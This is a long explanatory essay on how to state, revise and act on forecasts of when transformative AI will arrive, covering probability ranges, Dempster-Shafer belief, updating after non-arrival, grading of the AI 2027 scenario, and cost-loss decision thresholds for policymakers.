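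New evidence often fails to narrow a range. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, for example, moves a range of 10–50% to about 31–80%, which is wider. The odds at the top are still nine times the odds at the bottom, and that ratio can shrink only if the likelihood ratio differs across the range. Ranges are also harder to score than single numbers. If AGI arrives, a forecast of 10–50% earns a Brier score anywhere from 0.81 to 0.25, and a forecaster who says 0–100% can never be wrong.

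### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a way for policymakers to ask about ranges of probabilities. The brief, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, concerns AI catastrophes, but the method would work equally well for arrival dates. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides. One has a star, two are blank, and we know nothing about the other three.

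The die has at least one star and at most four, so the chance of rolling a star lies between 1/6 and 4/6, whatever the unseen sides show. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, the strength of the evidence in favour, and the upper figure Plausibility, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against. A single probability requires an assumption about the unseen sides. Lohn suggests 1/3, the share of stars on the sides we have seen. If each unseen side has a 50% chance of bearing a star, the probability is 5/12, or 42%. Laplace's rule gives each unseen side a 2/5 chance, which makes the probability 37%.

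In the die example, Belief and Plausibility match the lowest and highest credences in a set, but they come from a different theory. Dempster-Shafer theory divides a total weight of 1 among certainty that something will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn warns that when an analyst combines conflicting sources, the two figures may no longer be limits on the probability.

He calculates a single probability by dividing the first weight by the sum of the first two. The adviser's 30% could therefore stand for weights of 0.3, 0.7 and 0, or of 0.03, 0.07 and 0.9, and an official would want to know which she meant. In the first case she has all the information she needs and thinks transformative AI probably won't arrive in time. In the second she has a little evidence on each side and is otherwise ignorant, so the Plausibility is 93%.

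The same ambiguity causes trouble when an analyst combines experts' judgments. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because both have some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it. If the remainder represents certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the most common combination rule gives 4%, because each expert has now supplied strong evidence against it.

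Lohn concedes that the rules sometimes give paradoxical answers, and that experts may be worse at estimating Belief than probability because they have had less practice. We know that three sides of the die are missing because we know it has six, but nobody knows how much of the relevant evidence about transformative AI is missing, so a weight of 0.9 for ignorance would be another guess. The official can ignore the arithmetic and still ask the two questions Lohn recommends adding to any request for a probability: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?

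### Giving no number at all

The economist Tyler Cowen went further in 2023 and declined to estimate the danger from AI. Alexander quotes him in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* as writing that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels had any real idea of the changes they would bring, and that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI either. Cowen called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", like every other imaginable future, and concluded that we should go ahead with AI.

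Alexander accused him of sliding from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He thought people had for years made the same mistake about arrival dates, treating an unknown date as a distant one. He compared it to the early days of the coronavirus, when doctors told people to relax because there was no evidence that it spread between humans, although nobody had yet studied the question. Alexander also complained that "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%. His own estimate of the chance of extinction at the time was 33%.

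Cowen may not have been making that inference. A commenter on Richard Ngo's *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023) read Cowen as defending a rule of conduct. Our civilisation has done well by letting people act on their own judgement when nobody could foresee the results, the commenter took him to mean, and should keep doing so. People can follow that rule without believing that AI is safe. Cowen also argued that detailed predictions of disaster deserve distrust because destruction is much easier to describe than the many adjustments by which a society copes. If he is right, a vivid story of catastrophe is weak evidence that the catastrophe will happen.

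This argument is much better than the one Alexander attacked, but it still relies on a forecast. Cowen has to assume that AI resembles printing and fossil fuels closely enough for the rule that worked for them to work again. The same ignorance draws others toward the opposite policy. *Knightian Uncertainty*, a paper from Harvard Law School, holds that people sometimes cannot assign probabilities to outcomes they can imagine, possibly including some outcomes of AI. It describes the temptation to adopt the maximin rule, which selects the option with the least bad worst case. A government that followed this rule might stop AI development altogether. Ignorance alone supports neither policy, and officials who refuse to estimate when AI will arrive still have to decide how soon to be ready for it.

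### Whether such numbers belong in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower objection, to governments basing policy on these probabilities. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, and they are happy for researchers and companies to use them. But they hold that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They think a government that restricts AI because of a 10% risk of extinction must be able to explain the 10% to the people harmed by the restrictions, and that nobody can.

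Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that forecasters can communicate much with these numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears.

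A single number can hide how divided a forecaster is. Scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean of their beliefs, so someone torn equally between a risk of 0.01% and a risk of 10% would report about 5%. A reader who sees only that number can't tell that it combines two views, one a thousand times higher than the other.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development because these are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader replied that the uncertainty applies to this claim too. If the forecasts are as poor as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, it's hard to see how they can be confident in it. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

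Narayanan and Kapoor would probably answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That principle is reasonable for a ban but helps less with decisions that restrict nobody, such as how many AI specialists a ministry should hire. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where a forecaster can build up a relevant record, though they worry about how milestones are defined. They agreed with a 96% forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that AI would reach "parity" with humans before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams, which they thought meant little for policy.

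Their advice to forecasters also applies to arrival dates. They want forecasters to clearly explain the method and evidence behind every forecast, so that policymakers can judge whether it is good enough for the decision at hand.

### Speaking to people who treat doubt differently

Ngo, an AI researcher, noticed that many arguments about AI go wrong before they reach the substance, because people follow different norms for stating forecasts. Some follow what he calls inside-view norms and report what their model of the world implies. Others follow what he calls Knightian norms and first adjust for flaws and gaps in that model that they can't identify. In his example, one person gives a 90% chance of disaster because she sees hardly any plausible way to avoid it. The other replies that nobody can predict the future that well. They both get frustrated and never discuss her reasons.

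In the adviser's terms, the first person reported the model's probability and the second expected one that already allowed for model error. The adviser could cause the same confusion. If she says 44%, a listener may think she has already allowed for the model being wrong. If she says 30% and the official assumes it came straight from the model, he may adjust for model error a second time and get 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 9%, or about 22%.

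Ngo recommends describing the model behind a forecast where possible, for example by saying "I see very few ways this could take longer than ten years" instead of "it will happen within ten years". He also advises choosing words that would remain accurate with more or less doubt, and telling listeners how much doubt any number includes. Some commenters thought he was treating a real disagreement about how to reason as a misunderstanding. He agreed that the disagreement is often deep, but thought people could set it aside and talk about AI first.

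He also admits to a bad habit he shares with others who follow Knightian norms. They might think a claim is 30% likely to be true and 20% likely to be false, with the other 50% unknown, but report "30% true, 70% false" because they think the claim has the burden of proof. Someone who put the burden on the other side would report 80% true. The adviser can avoid this problem by stating both her fallback and how much she considers unknown.

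### A statement the official can use

The adviser's full answer could read:

> I define transformative AI as AI that, during some twelve-month period, makes worldwide technological progress at least twice as fast as its average pace from 2015 to 2024. As of 5 December 2026, I give it a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 30% by the end of 2031 and 50% by the end of 2036, and a 25% chance of arriving after 2100 or never. These figures allow for attempts to slow AI down. If no government or leading company delays it by more than six months, my figure for 2031 is 36%. The chance that your judges will have agreed by then that it has arrived is 28%, because they may need time to recognise the change. My trend model gives 44% by the end of 2031, but I think there is a 40% chance that the model is wrong, in which case I would say 9%. Other choices I consider reasonable would put my 2031 forecast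 between 18% and 40%. I expect transformative AI this early mainly because AI is already speeding up AI research. My main reason for doubt is that technology as a whole also depends on factories, laboratories and regulators, and nobody has yet seen AI double its overall pace.

She can attach the figures behind her percentiles, so that the official can replace any he disagrees with.

| Arrival by the end of | Trend model | Fallback | Forecast with 40% model error |
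|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 14% | 4% | 10% |
| 2031 | 44% | 9% | 30% |
| 2036 | 71% | 18% | 50% |
| 2100 | 98% | 40% | 75% |

Her yearly hazard is about 5% until the end of 2028, 8% for the next three years and between 6% and 7% for the five after that, then averages about 1% for the rest of the century. This drop has a stated cause, unlike the one in Alexander's figures. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, the chance that her model is wrong rises from 40% to about 66%, and the expected wait under her fallback is much longer.

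## Revising the forecast as time passes

The adviser can already work out part of how her forecast should change. She gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and 30% by the end of 2031. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2028 and she has learned nothing else, her forecast for 2031 should fall to 20/90, or 22%. Her trust in her trend model should barely change. The model gave 14% by the end of 2028 and her fallback gave 4%, so if the AI hasn't arrived by then, the chance that the model is wrong rises only from 40% to 43%. She can give the official these figures now, so that he doesn't mistake the lower forecast for a change of mind.

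### What a year without arrival shows

Suppose a colleague gives equal weight to two views of how soon the transition will arrive. If it hasn't arrived yet, its chance of arriving in any given year is 20% on the fast view and 2% on the slow view. Her overall probability of arrival next year is therefore 11%.

If a forecaster gives equal credence to a fast world, where the transition has a 20% chance of arriving each year, and a slow world, where it has a 2% chance, her overall forecast for the first year is 11%. The chance of three years passing without the transition is 0.8³, or 51%, in the fast world and 0.98³, or 94%, in the slow one, so such a wait favours the slow world by 1.8 to 1. After it, her credence in the fast world falls from 50% to 35%, and her forecast for the following year falls from 11% to 8%.

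| Years without arrival | Credence in the fast world | Chance in the next year | Median arrival, in years from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% | 8 |
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 11 |
| 3 | 35% | 8% | 17 |
| 5 | 27% | 7% | 24 |
| 10 | 12% | 4% | 38 |

Three years without the transition are modest evidence against the fast world, but much stronger evidence against a forecast that put 95% on arrival within those years. The probability of seeing no transition in that time was 5% under that forecast and 94% in the slow world. An official who had given the forecast and the slow world equal weight should now give the forecast about 5%.

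The probability that an event will happen soon can also rise as time passes without it. Suppose someone is 99% sure that an event will happen on one of the next 1,000 days, each equally likely. After 990 days without it, she should think it only about 50% likely to happen at all. But the probability she gives to the next day should have risen from about 0.1% to 5%, because so few days are left. Similarly, if forecasters think AI is approaching a threshold, a year without the transition can lower their confidence that the threshold exists while raising the probability they give to the transition happening in the next year.

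### Why expected changes should cancel out

The averaging rule that applied to Demski's timeline also applies to the colleague's 50% credence in the fast world. There is a 27% chance that the technology will have arrived in three years, in which case she should be 89% sure that she was in the fast world. If it hasn't arrived, which has a 73% chance, her credence should fall to 35%. The average of 89% and 35%, weighted by those chances, is 50%. If it were 60%, she would already expect the evidence to raise her credence on average, so she should raise it today.

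An observation can count in favour of a claim only if its absence would have counted against it. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project applied this to the views of AI company researchers who expected automated research soon. If nobody at the companies had thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that this would happen, so the fact that some do think so is a little evidence that it will.

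The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to his own fears in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He expected to worry more once he encountered more capable AI, although he already believed it was coming, and argued that he should take that future worry into account now.

A run of revisions in one direction can be a sign that a forecaster is breaking the rule. According to the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland's median date for AGI was 2060 in 2021, then moved to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, in April 2025, 2031. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction only one time in 16. Lifland had deliberately leaned late because he thought people interested in AI were inclined to expect AGI early, and he seems to have leaned too far. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the revisions all responded to the same few years of progress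 in language models.

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed claim, such as arrival by 2031, and not to a median date. The colleague's median moves nine years later over the first three years, even though she has made no mistake. A forecaster's uncertainty can also change in a predictable way. An author at the AI Futures Project said that a year of data should narrow the group's forecast on average, but that signs of a longer wait could widen it by spreading the probability over more distant years.

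Zvi Mowshowitz accused many forecasters of breaking the rule that a forecast should already reflect the evidence the forecaster expects to see. They had moved their dates sharply earlier after METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026, and he asked what they had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to say. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to some milestone in 2027 and would go to 60% after a striking report. If she thinks such a report is 4% likely, any other result should lower her forecast only to about 29%. If she thinks it is 40% likely, any other result should lower her forecast to 10%. People who half expected the striking report, and would have barely changed their forecasts after an unremarkable one, should have forecast earlier dates before reading it.

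The AI Futures Project can partly defend the size of its change. According to Lifland and colleagues, even their most aggressive model in August gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's figures implied, so a large change was the right response to the surprise. But Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks before the report, Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The forecasters should have made part of the change then.

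A surprise of that size is also evidence against the model that produced the forecast. Suppose Lifland's group had put the chance of model error at 20%, and a different model would have given the result a 15% chance. Seeing the result should raise the chance that their model is wrong to about 48%. The group looked for mistakes and reached no firm conclusion. One of its new forecasts still came from the old model, using only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. That forecast should have a wider interval than the model gives it.

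### Milestones set in advance

The colleague would learn faster from an intermediate milestone than from the absence of the final event. Suppose she gives AI an 80% chance of running a specified kind of research project unaided by the end of 2027 in the fast world, and a 30% chance in the slow one. If it does, her credence in the fast world rises from 50% to 73%. If it doesn't, her credence falls to 22%. A year without the final event would lower it only to 45%. She has to write down both probabilities beforehand, because afterwards she could easily persuade herself that she had expected the same result in the slow world.

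Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, judged progress against a marker of this kind. If progress had been very fast, AI might have been able to complete tasks that take a person eight hours with 50% success on METR's tests by August 2025, but it could not. The length of task AI could do was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024, and he concluded that progress was somewhat but not much faster than before.

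Doubters can set milestones too. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected Anthropic's prediction to be clearly false by the middle of 2027. It also described what to expect by early 2027 instead, including AI that speeds up research engineering at the leading companies by perhaps a factor of two. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic reached that speedup some months early. Someone who shared the article's view should therefore doubt a little less, even if AGI doesn't arrive on Anthropic's date.

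Milestones fail when they don't track what they are meant to indicate. Task length is a good example because it depends so much on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can handle software tasks about 20 times longer than METR's figure when the results are easy and cheap to check. Its author had expected a factor of four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the length AI can handle is two or three times shorter than METR's figure. If that figure were 12 hours, AI could handle easily checked tasks six working weeks long, but randomly chosen ones only about half a day long. A forecaster whose milestone was "month-long tasks" could then call it met or missed, depending on which tasks she counted.

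In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar complaint about the speed of AI research. People who forecast late dates often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think progress in other fields will have to wait for data from those fields. METR's report doesn't help settle that disagreement. Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration, because METR didn't rule out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. If that power had grown at twice its usual rate, one model implies that overall progress would have been 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

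The staff surveys behind such estimates are weak as well. Tadepalli calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, and the median answer was 40% of the team, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. (OpenAI's question compared its newest AI with an older model, so the gain over having no AI would be larger.)

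### How AI 2027 has fared

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a long list of milestones. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compare how far each measure has moved with how far it moved in the scenario. In February 2026, they estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

They then stretch the remaining schedule to match. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, which puts the date at December 2027. They also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they move the date to mid-2028.

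The AI Futures Project lists the predictions that missed:

- The best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repairs, was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.
- AI sped up research less than the scenario said, mainly because the authors now think they had overestimated the speed-up at the start.
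- The leading American companies were at most two months apart, while the scenario gave the leader a margin of three to nine months.

Revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion for OpenAI against a predicted $18 billion.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, revised the grade in August to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined. At 75%, AI would take over coding in about August 2027. By the time of the update, the scenario also seemed to have been wrong about politics. It predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the authors had not heard of a merger and thought they would have if it had happened. They were most wrong about how much the public would come to care about AI.

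These grades are useful, but they depend on which predictions are included and what progress is measured against. The August grade left out old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the rise from 65% is partly due to the different list. In February, METR's measure of task length was moving at 1.04 times the pace of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. A critic could fairly say that the published curve is the one that should be graded.

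Later evidence puts AI progress ahead of the scenario on research speed, the measure its authors care about most, but behind it on the length of coding tasks AI can complete, which outsiders can check most easily. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's estimate put AI's contribution to research speed five months ahead of the scenario. But under the milestone in the February grading, AI progressing at the scenario's pace would complete three-week coding tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. METR's latest figure is far short of that, at about one week with 50% reliability, and Naam finds that real tasks inside OpenAI also lag behind the scenario.

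An outsider has also built a tracker, described in *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*. AI agents gather evidence on each prediction every week, and a person approves any change in its status. Each entry lists in advance what would change its status, while the authors' own percentages come without such criteria.

### The charge of postponement

The authors' median dates for AGI, shown in the table, have moved a good deal. They define AGI as AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

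| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

They moved their dates slightly earlier again in August. In November the whole group moved its dates much earlier. They now think AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. Lifland's median for that milestone had been about 2030.

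Between April and November 2025, both men only moved their dates later, which drew criticism. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a late-2025 post addressed to the effective altruism movement, complains that "AI 2027, which was actually AI 2028, is now AI 2029". It compares these changes to Elon Musk's predictions, made about seven times since 2018, that Tesla's cars would drive themselves within roughly a year. It also associates the futurist Ray Kurzweil with a subtler evasion, reinterpreting events until the forecast looks "essentially correct".

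Press coverage made the delay look longer than it was. The AI Futures Project complains that newspapers compared 2027, the year it had once thought most likely, with its later medians. Kokotajlo's median actually moved by about two and a half years.

A slipping date doesn't by itself show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. According to the post, the median on the forecasting site Metaculus went from 2030 to 2033 within a year, but the colleague with two worlds also moves her median by nearly three years in her first year of waiting. Whether the slip counts against a forecaster depends on the probability they gave to the earlier date. If Musk meant 80% each time he said "next year", the chance of seven failures in a row was about 1 in 78,000. Someone who said 15% each year would see seven failures about a third of the time, and could honestly say 15% again.

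According to the post, moving a forecast date is not wrong in itself, but there is probably no easy way to tell when doing so repeats the same mistake. A workable test is whether the forecaster said beforehand what evidence would move the forecast in each direction, and then revised it accordingly by about the right amount. An evasive forecaster changes the date but remains just as confident, whatever the result.

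The AI Futures Project passes most of this test. It moved its forecast later when progress was disappointing and earlier when progress sped up, and it named the measures it would follow. It does less well on fixing thresholds in advance. Kokotajlo had put the length of task that AI would need to master before it could take over coding at three years. In the project's April update, he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The change may have been right, but nobody could have predicted it from his earlier writing.

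The next test will be harder because the November forecast assumes no substantial slowdown. The critical post predicted in 2025 that when AGI failed to appear, believers would say safety efforts had delayed it. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model. If 2027 ends without an automated researcher, the group could blame such delays honestly or use them as an excuse, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. The group should say now how long a delay would count as substantial, as the adviser did when she set her threshold at six months.

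The recent record also contradicts the charge's assumption that forecasters have mostly been too early. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little. Company leaders had expected slightly too much, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he found that his own forecasts had been too low as well.

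### When failed warnings count against later ones

Scott Alexander defends people who warn early and are wrong at first. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, he imagines a doctor who tells a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug might be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

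The doctor never said that any particular dose would kill. Alexander makes the same point with numbers, using the war in Ukraine. He compares a theory that each new Western weapon brings a 2% chance of a Russian nuclear strike with a theory that the chance is zero. After three weapons and no strike, someone who began with even odds should still give the first theory a 48.5% chance of being true.

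He limits the argument to dangers that grow as something increases, such as a dose or a technology's power. His counterexample is a woman who announces before every election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. That danger doesn't grow with each election, so her failed predictions should count against her, and they should do so quickly if she claimed to be nearly sure.

A sceptic can fairly object that Alexander's argument assumes what is in dispute, since the drug might be harmless at any dose a person could swallow. A forecaster can answer this by giving some probability to "never" and raising it after each false alarm, as in the example of the 1,000 days. That probability grows slowly at first but can reach one half by the end.

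Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a catastrophic disaster or an overthrown government within six months. Suppose an official gives equal weight to Christiano's view and a much calmer one, and the six months pass quietly. The weight on Christiano's view should then fall from 50% to 47% if he meant 10%, or to 9% if he meant 90%. The official should ask Christiano for the number now, because by May each side will remember the phrase differently.

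## Acting on a wide forecast

The official can decide whether to prepare for transformative AI without knowing when it will arrive. He only needs to know whether its probability is high enough to justify the cost of preparing, and a rough forecast is often enough for that.

### How likely is likely enough

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would avoid a loss of *L* if the event happened. If the event has probability *p*, the expected loss without the precaution is *p* × *L*, so the precaution is worth paying for if *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. With a cost of 1 and an avoided loss of 20, the threshold is 5%.

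The rule comes from weather forecasting. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces it to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. The paper tests forecasts at many thresholds because some users act on a small chance of a severe storm, while others wait until it is nearly certain. One forecast can therefore justify different decisions. The adviser's 30% justifies a precaution that costs 20% of the loss it would avoid, but not one that costs 40%.

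After hearing two overconfident experts, the official had forecasts of about 28% and 18%. Both are far above 5%, so for a precaution that cheap he needn't decide which is better. The choice matters only when the threshold falls between them, as it does for the second measure in this table. (The costs and losses are invented.)

| Measure | Cost | Loss avoided | Threshold | At 18% | At 28% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
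| Hire specialists who can test AI systems | 1 | 20 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Fund a large retraining programme | 5 | 20 | 25% | No | Yes |
| Stop companies building AI data centres | 12 | 20 | 60% | No | No |

Even for the retraining programme, a mistake costs less than one might expect. If 18% is the better forecast and he funds the programme anyway, he spends 5 to avoid an expected loss of 3.6, a net cost of 1.4. If 28% is better and he refuses, he saves 5 but accepts an expected loss of 5.6, a net cost of 0.6. Failing to hire the specialists at 28% would be much worse, at a net cost of 4.6, but that decision looks easy.

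The same test shows when the method of pooling other people's forecasts matters. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) combine forecasts of 30% and 80% and get 55% by averaging them, or 63% by multiplying their odds. Someone with a threshold of 50% would act on either answer, but someone with a threshold of 60% would act only on the second.

An event can be worth preparing for even if it probably won't happen. If the official took precautions against twenty separate dangers, each with a 5% chance of happening, he would expect to need only one of them. The other nineteen would look like waste afterwards, but if each precaution cost 1 and the one he needed prevented a loss of 20, the whole set would break even. He can therefore hire the specialists and still tell a journalist that transformative AI probably won't arrive by 2031. If it doesn't, that won't show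 that he was wrong to hire them.

### Chappell's argument from a 1% chance

The philosopher Richard Chappell argues for preparation from a much lower probability than the adviser's. His argument concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and has four steps:

- People will develop superintelligence eventually, because nothing in principle prevents it.
- We can't be confident that it is more than a decade away, and should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
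- The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it.
- We shouldn't neglect a credible near-term risk of human extinction or disempowerment.

Chappell concludes that the risk calls for urgent research and precautions. An AI researcher who disagreed put the chance of superintelligence arriving in any single decade at far below 1%. The researcher argued that current language models can't recognise which abilities they lack and learn them efficiently, so their progress isn't evidence that superintelligence is near. Chappell answered that the chance is higher than usual in a decade when AI has surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts think superintelligence could come soon.

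Ignorance alone doesn't guarantee a probability as high as Chappell's 1%. Davidson's formula with a pessimistic *p* of 1/1000 gives even AGI only a 0.5% chance within five years. But the critic would need to be very sure to stay far below 1%. Someone who is 90% sure that current methods won't produce superintelligence, and would otherwise give it a 10% chance within five years, still ends up at 1% overall.

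In *x risk agnosticism*, Chappell makes a similar case about global catastrophes of every kind. He doesn't know whether to base his estimate of the danger on humanity's survival so far, expert opinion or the arguments about each threat, so he divides his belief among these methods. Some produce alarming estimates, and he ends up at about 1% for this century, though he admits his numbers are basically made up. He compares the risk to that of a nuclear power plant. He trusts that any given reactor has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophic failure in his lifetime, but he still wants it to have safety engineers.

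People often object that an argument like this could justify anything, since a large enough stake makes up for even the smallest probability. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a guide to the problem, compares a charity that will certainly save one life with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten lives on average, so it seems better. But a charity with a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives also saves ten on average, and few people would let someone die for that chance.

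It is surprisingly hard to reject the last charity without also rejecting something sensible. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of life. The devil offers a ticket for ten years that works with 99.9% probability, then one for a hundred years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory for judging such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

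- It recommends giving up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one.
- It permits refusing an enormous gain in order to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- It allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Chappell's argument doesn't depend on solving this puzzle, because 1% isn't tiny. People insure their homes against smaller risks. But 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, and the chance that a particular project prevents a disaster is far smaller. Suppose superintelligence, if it arrives, has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a project would remove a thousandth of that danger. The project then has a one in a million chance of saving humanity.

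That is still an average of 8,000 lives saved among the 8 billion people now alive, so a government could justify the project by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without counting future generations. Chappell cites Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman as arguing that work on such risks passes that test. But the answer depends heavily on the assumed thousandth, which nobody has measured.

Chappell's critic also objected that the proposed work may not help. He argued that nobody can make a technology safe before it exists, and that governments don't know what to regulate, short of banning AI research altogether. This objection is harder to answer than the one about tiny probabilities. If the official's specialists had only a 1 in 10 chance of being useful, the average loss they avoid would fall from 20 to 2, and the threshold for hiring them would rise from 5% to 50%. The adviser's 30% would no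 longer justify hiring them. The objection is weaker for people who test AI systems, because they can find dangers in the systems companies already have, than for research that tries to anticipate a design nobody has yet thought of.

The critic also said that AI risk isn't neglected, since companies, universities and governments already work on it. The official can account for what else the money could do by counting the benefit of the best alternative as the cost. If the money for the specialists would bring benefits worth 3 in a hospital, their real cost is 3 and the threshold is 15%. One participant in the same discussion agreed that society should spend something on the risk of AGI within ten years, but gives their own donations to animal welfare.

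Chappell thinks that spending 0.001% of the world's resources on preventing catastrophes would be imprudently low, but he also rejects spending 99.9% and doesn't claim that AI should come before everything else. His argument gives the official a good reason to do something, but the official can't use it to decide where in that huge range to stop.

### Preparing for early and late dates

The official also has to decide which arrival dates to prepare for. In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord warns that ministers who hear that experts are uncertain may choose whichever credible date they prefer. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as normal because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. A minister who plans only for 2027 because an emergency would suit his politics makes the same mistake.

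Ord recommends a portfolio of work. Some of it should hedge against AI arriving soon, because that is when the world would be least prepared, and should get somewhat more effort than the probability alone would justify. The portfolio should also include work that produces results only after several years, such as founding a research field, training students or completing a PhD.

Toby Ord's example of slow work is a book, which needs about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He once thought it was too late to write another book after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, but now thinks that argument is weaker than it seemed.

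Suppose the book would be worth 10 if it came out in time, and the writer's best quick project is worth 6. The book's expected value is then 8 on Ord's forecast and 7 on the adviser's, and it remains the better choice until the chance of arrival within five years reaches 40%. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. He also recognises, in favour of quicker work, that few people work on AI safety now, so effort today may achieve more than the same effort later.

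Slow work should also suit the conditions that will exist when it is finished. Ord points out that by 2035 the leading AI companies may be different, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. A plan that depends on today's chief executives is useful mainly if AI comes soon. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for AI arriving early, while people who already work on AI safety may do too little to prepare for it arriving later.

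Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) examines whether a person's effort does more good if AI comes soon. It compares the good that effort would do, which it calls leverage, in worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. People often argue that leverage is highest in the early world, because fewer people are working on the problem and the risk of AI seizing control is greater. The note adds that a longer wait gives people time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better.

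How good the future would be without an AI takeover also matters. The note's two authors separately estimated the chances of avoiding extreme concentrations of power, other catastrophes and bad values becoming permanent, then multiplied them. One got 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. The other got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. They disagree by a factor of three to five about how good the future will be, but both rate 2035 highest, at 29% and 54% above their 2027 estimates. Reducing the risk of a takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

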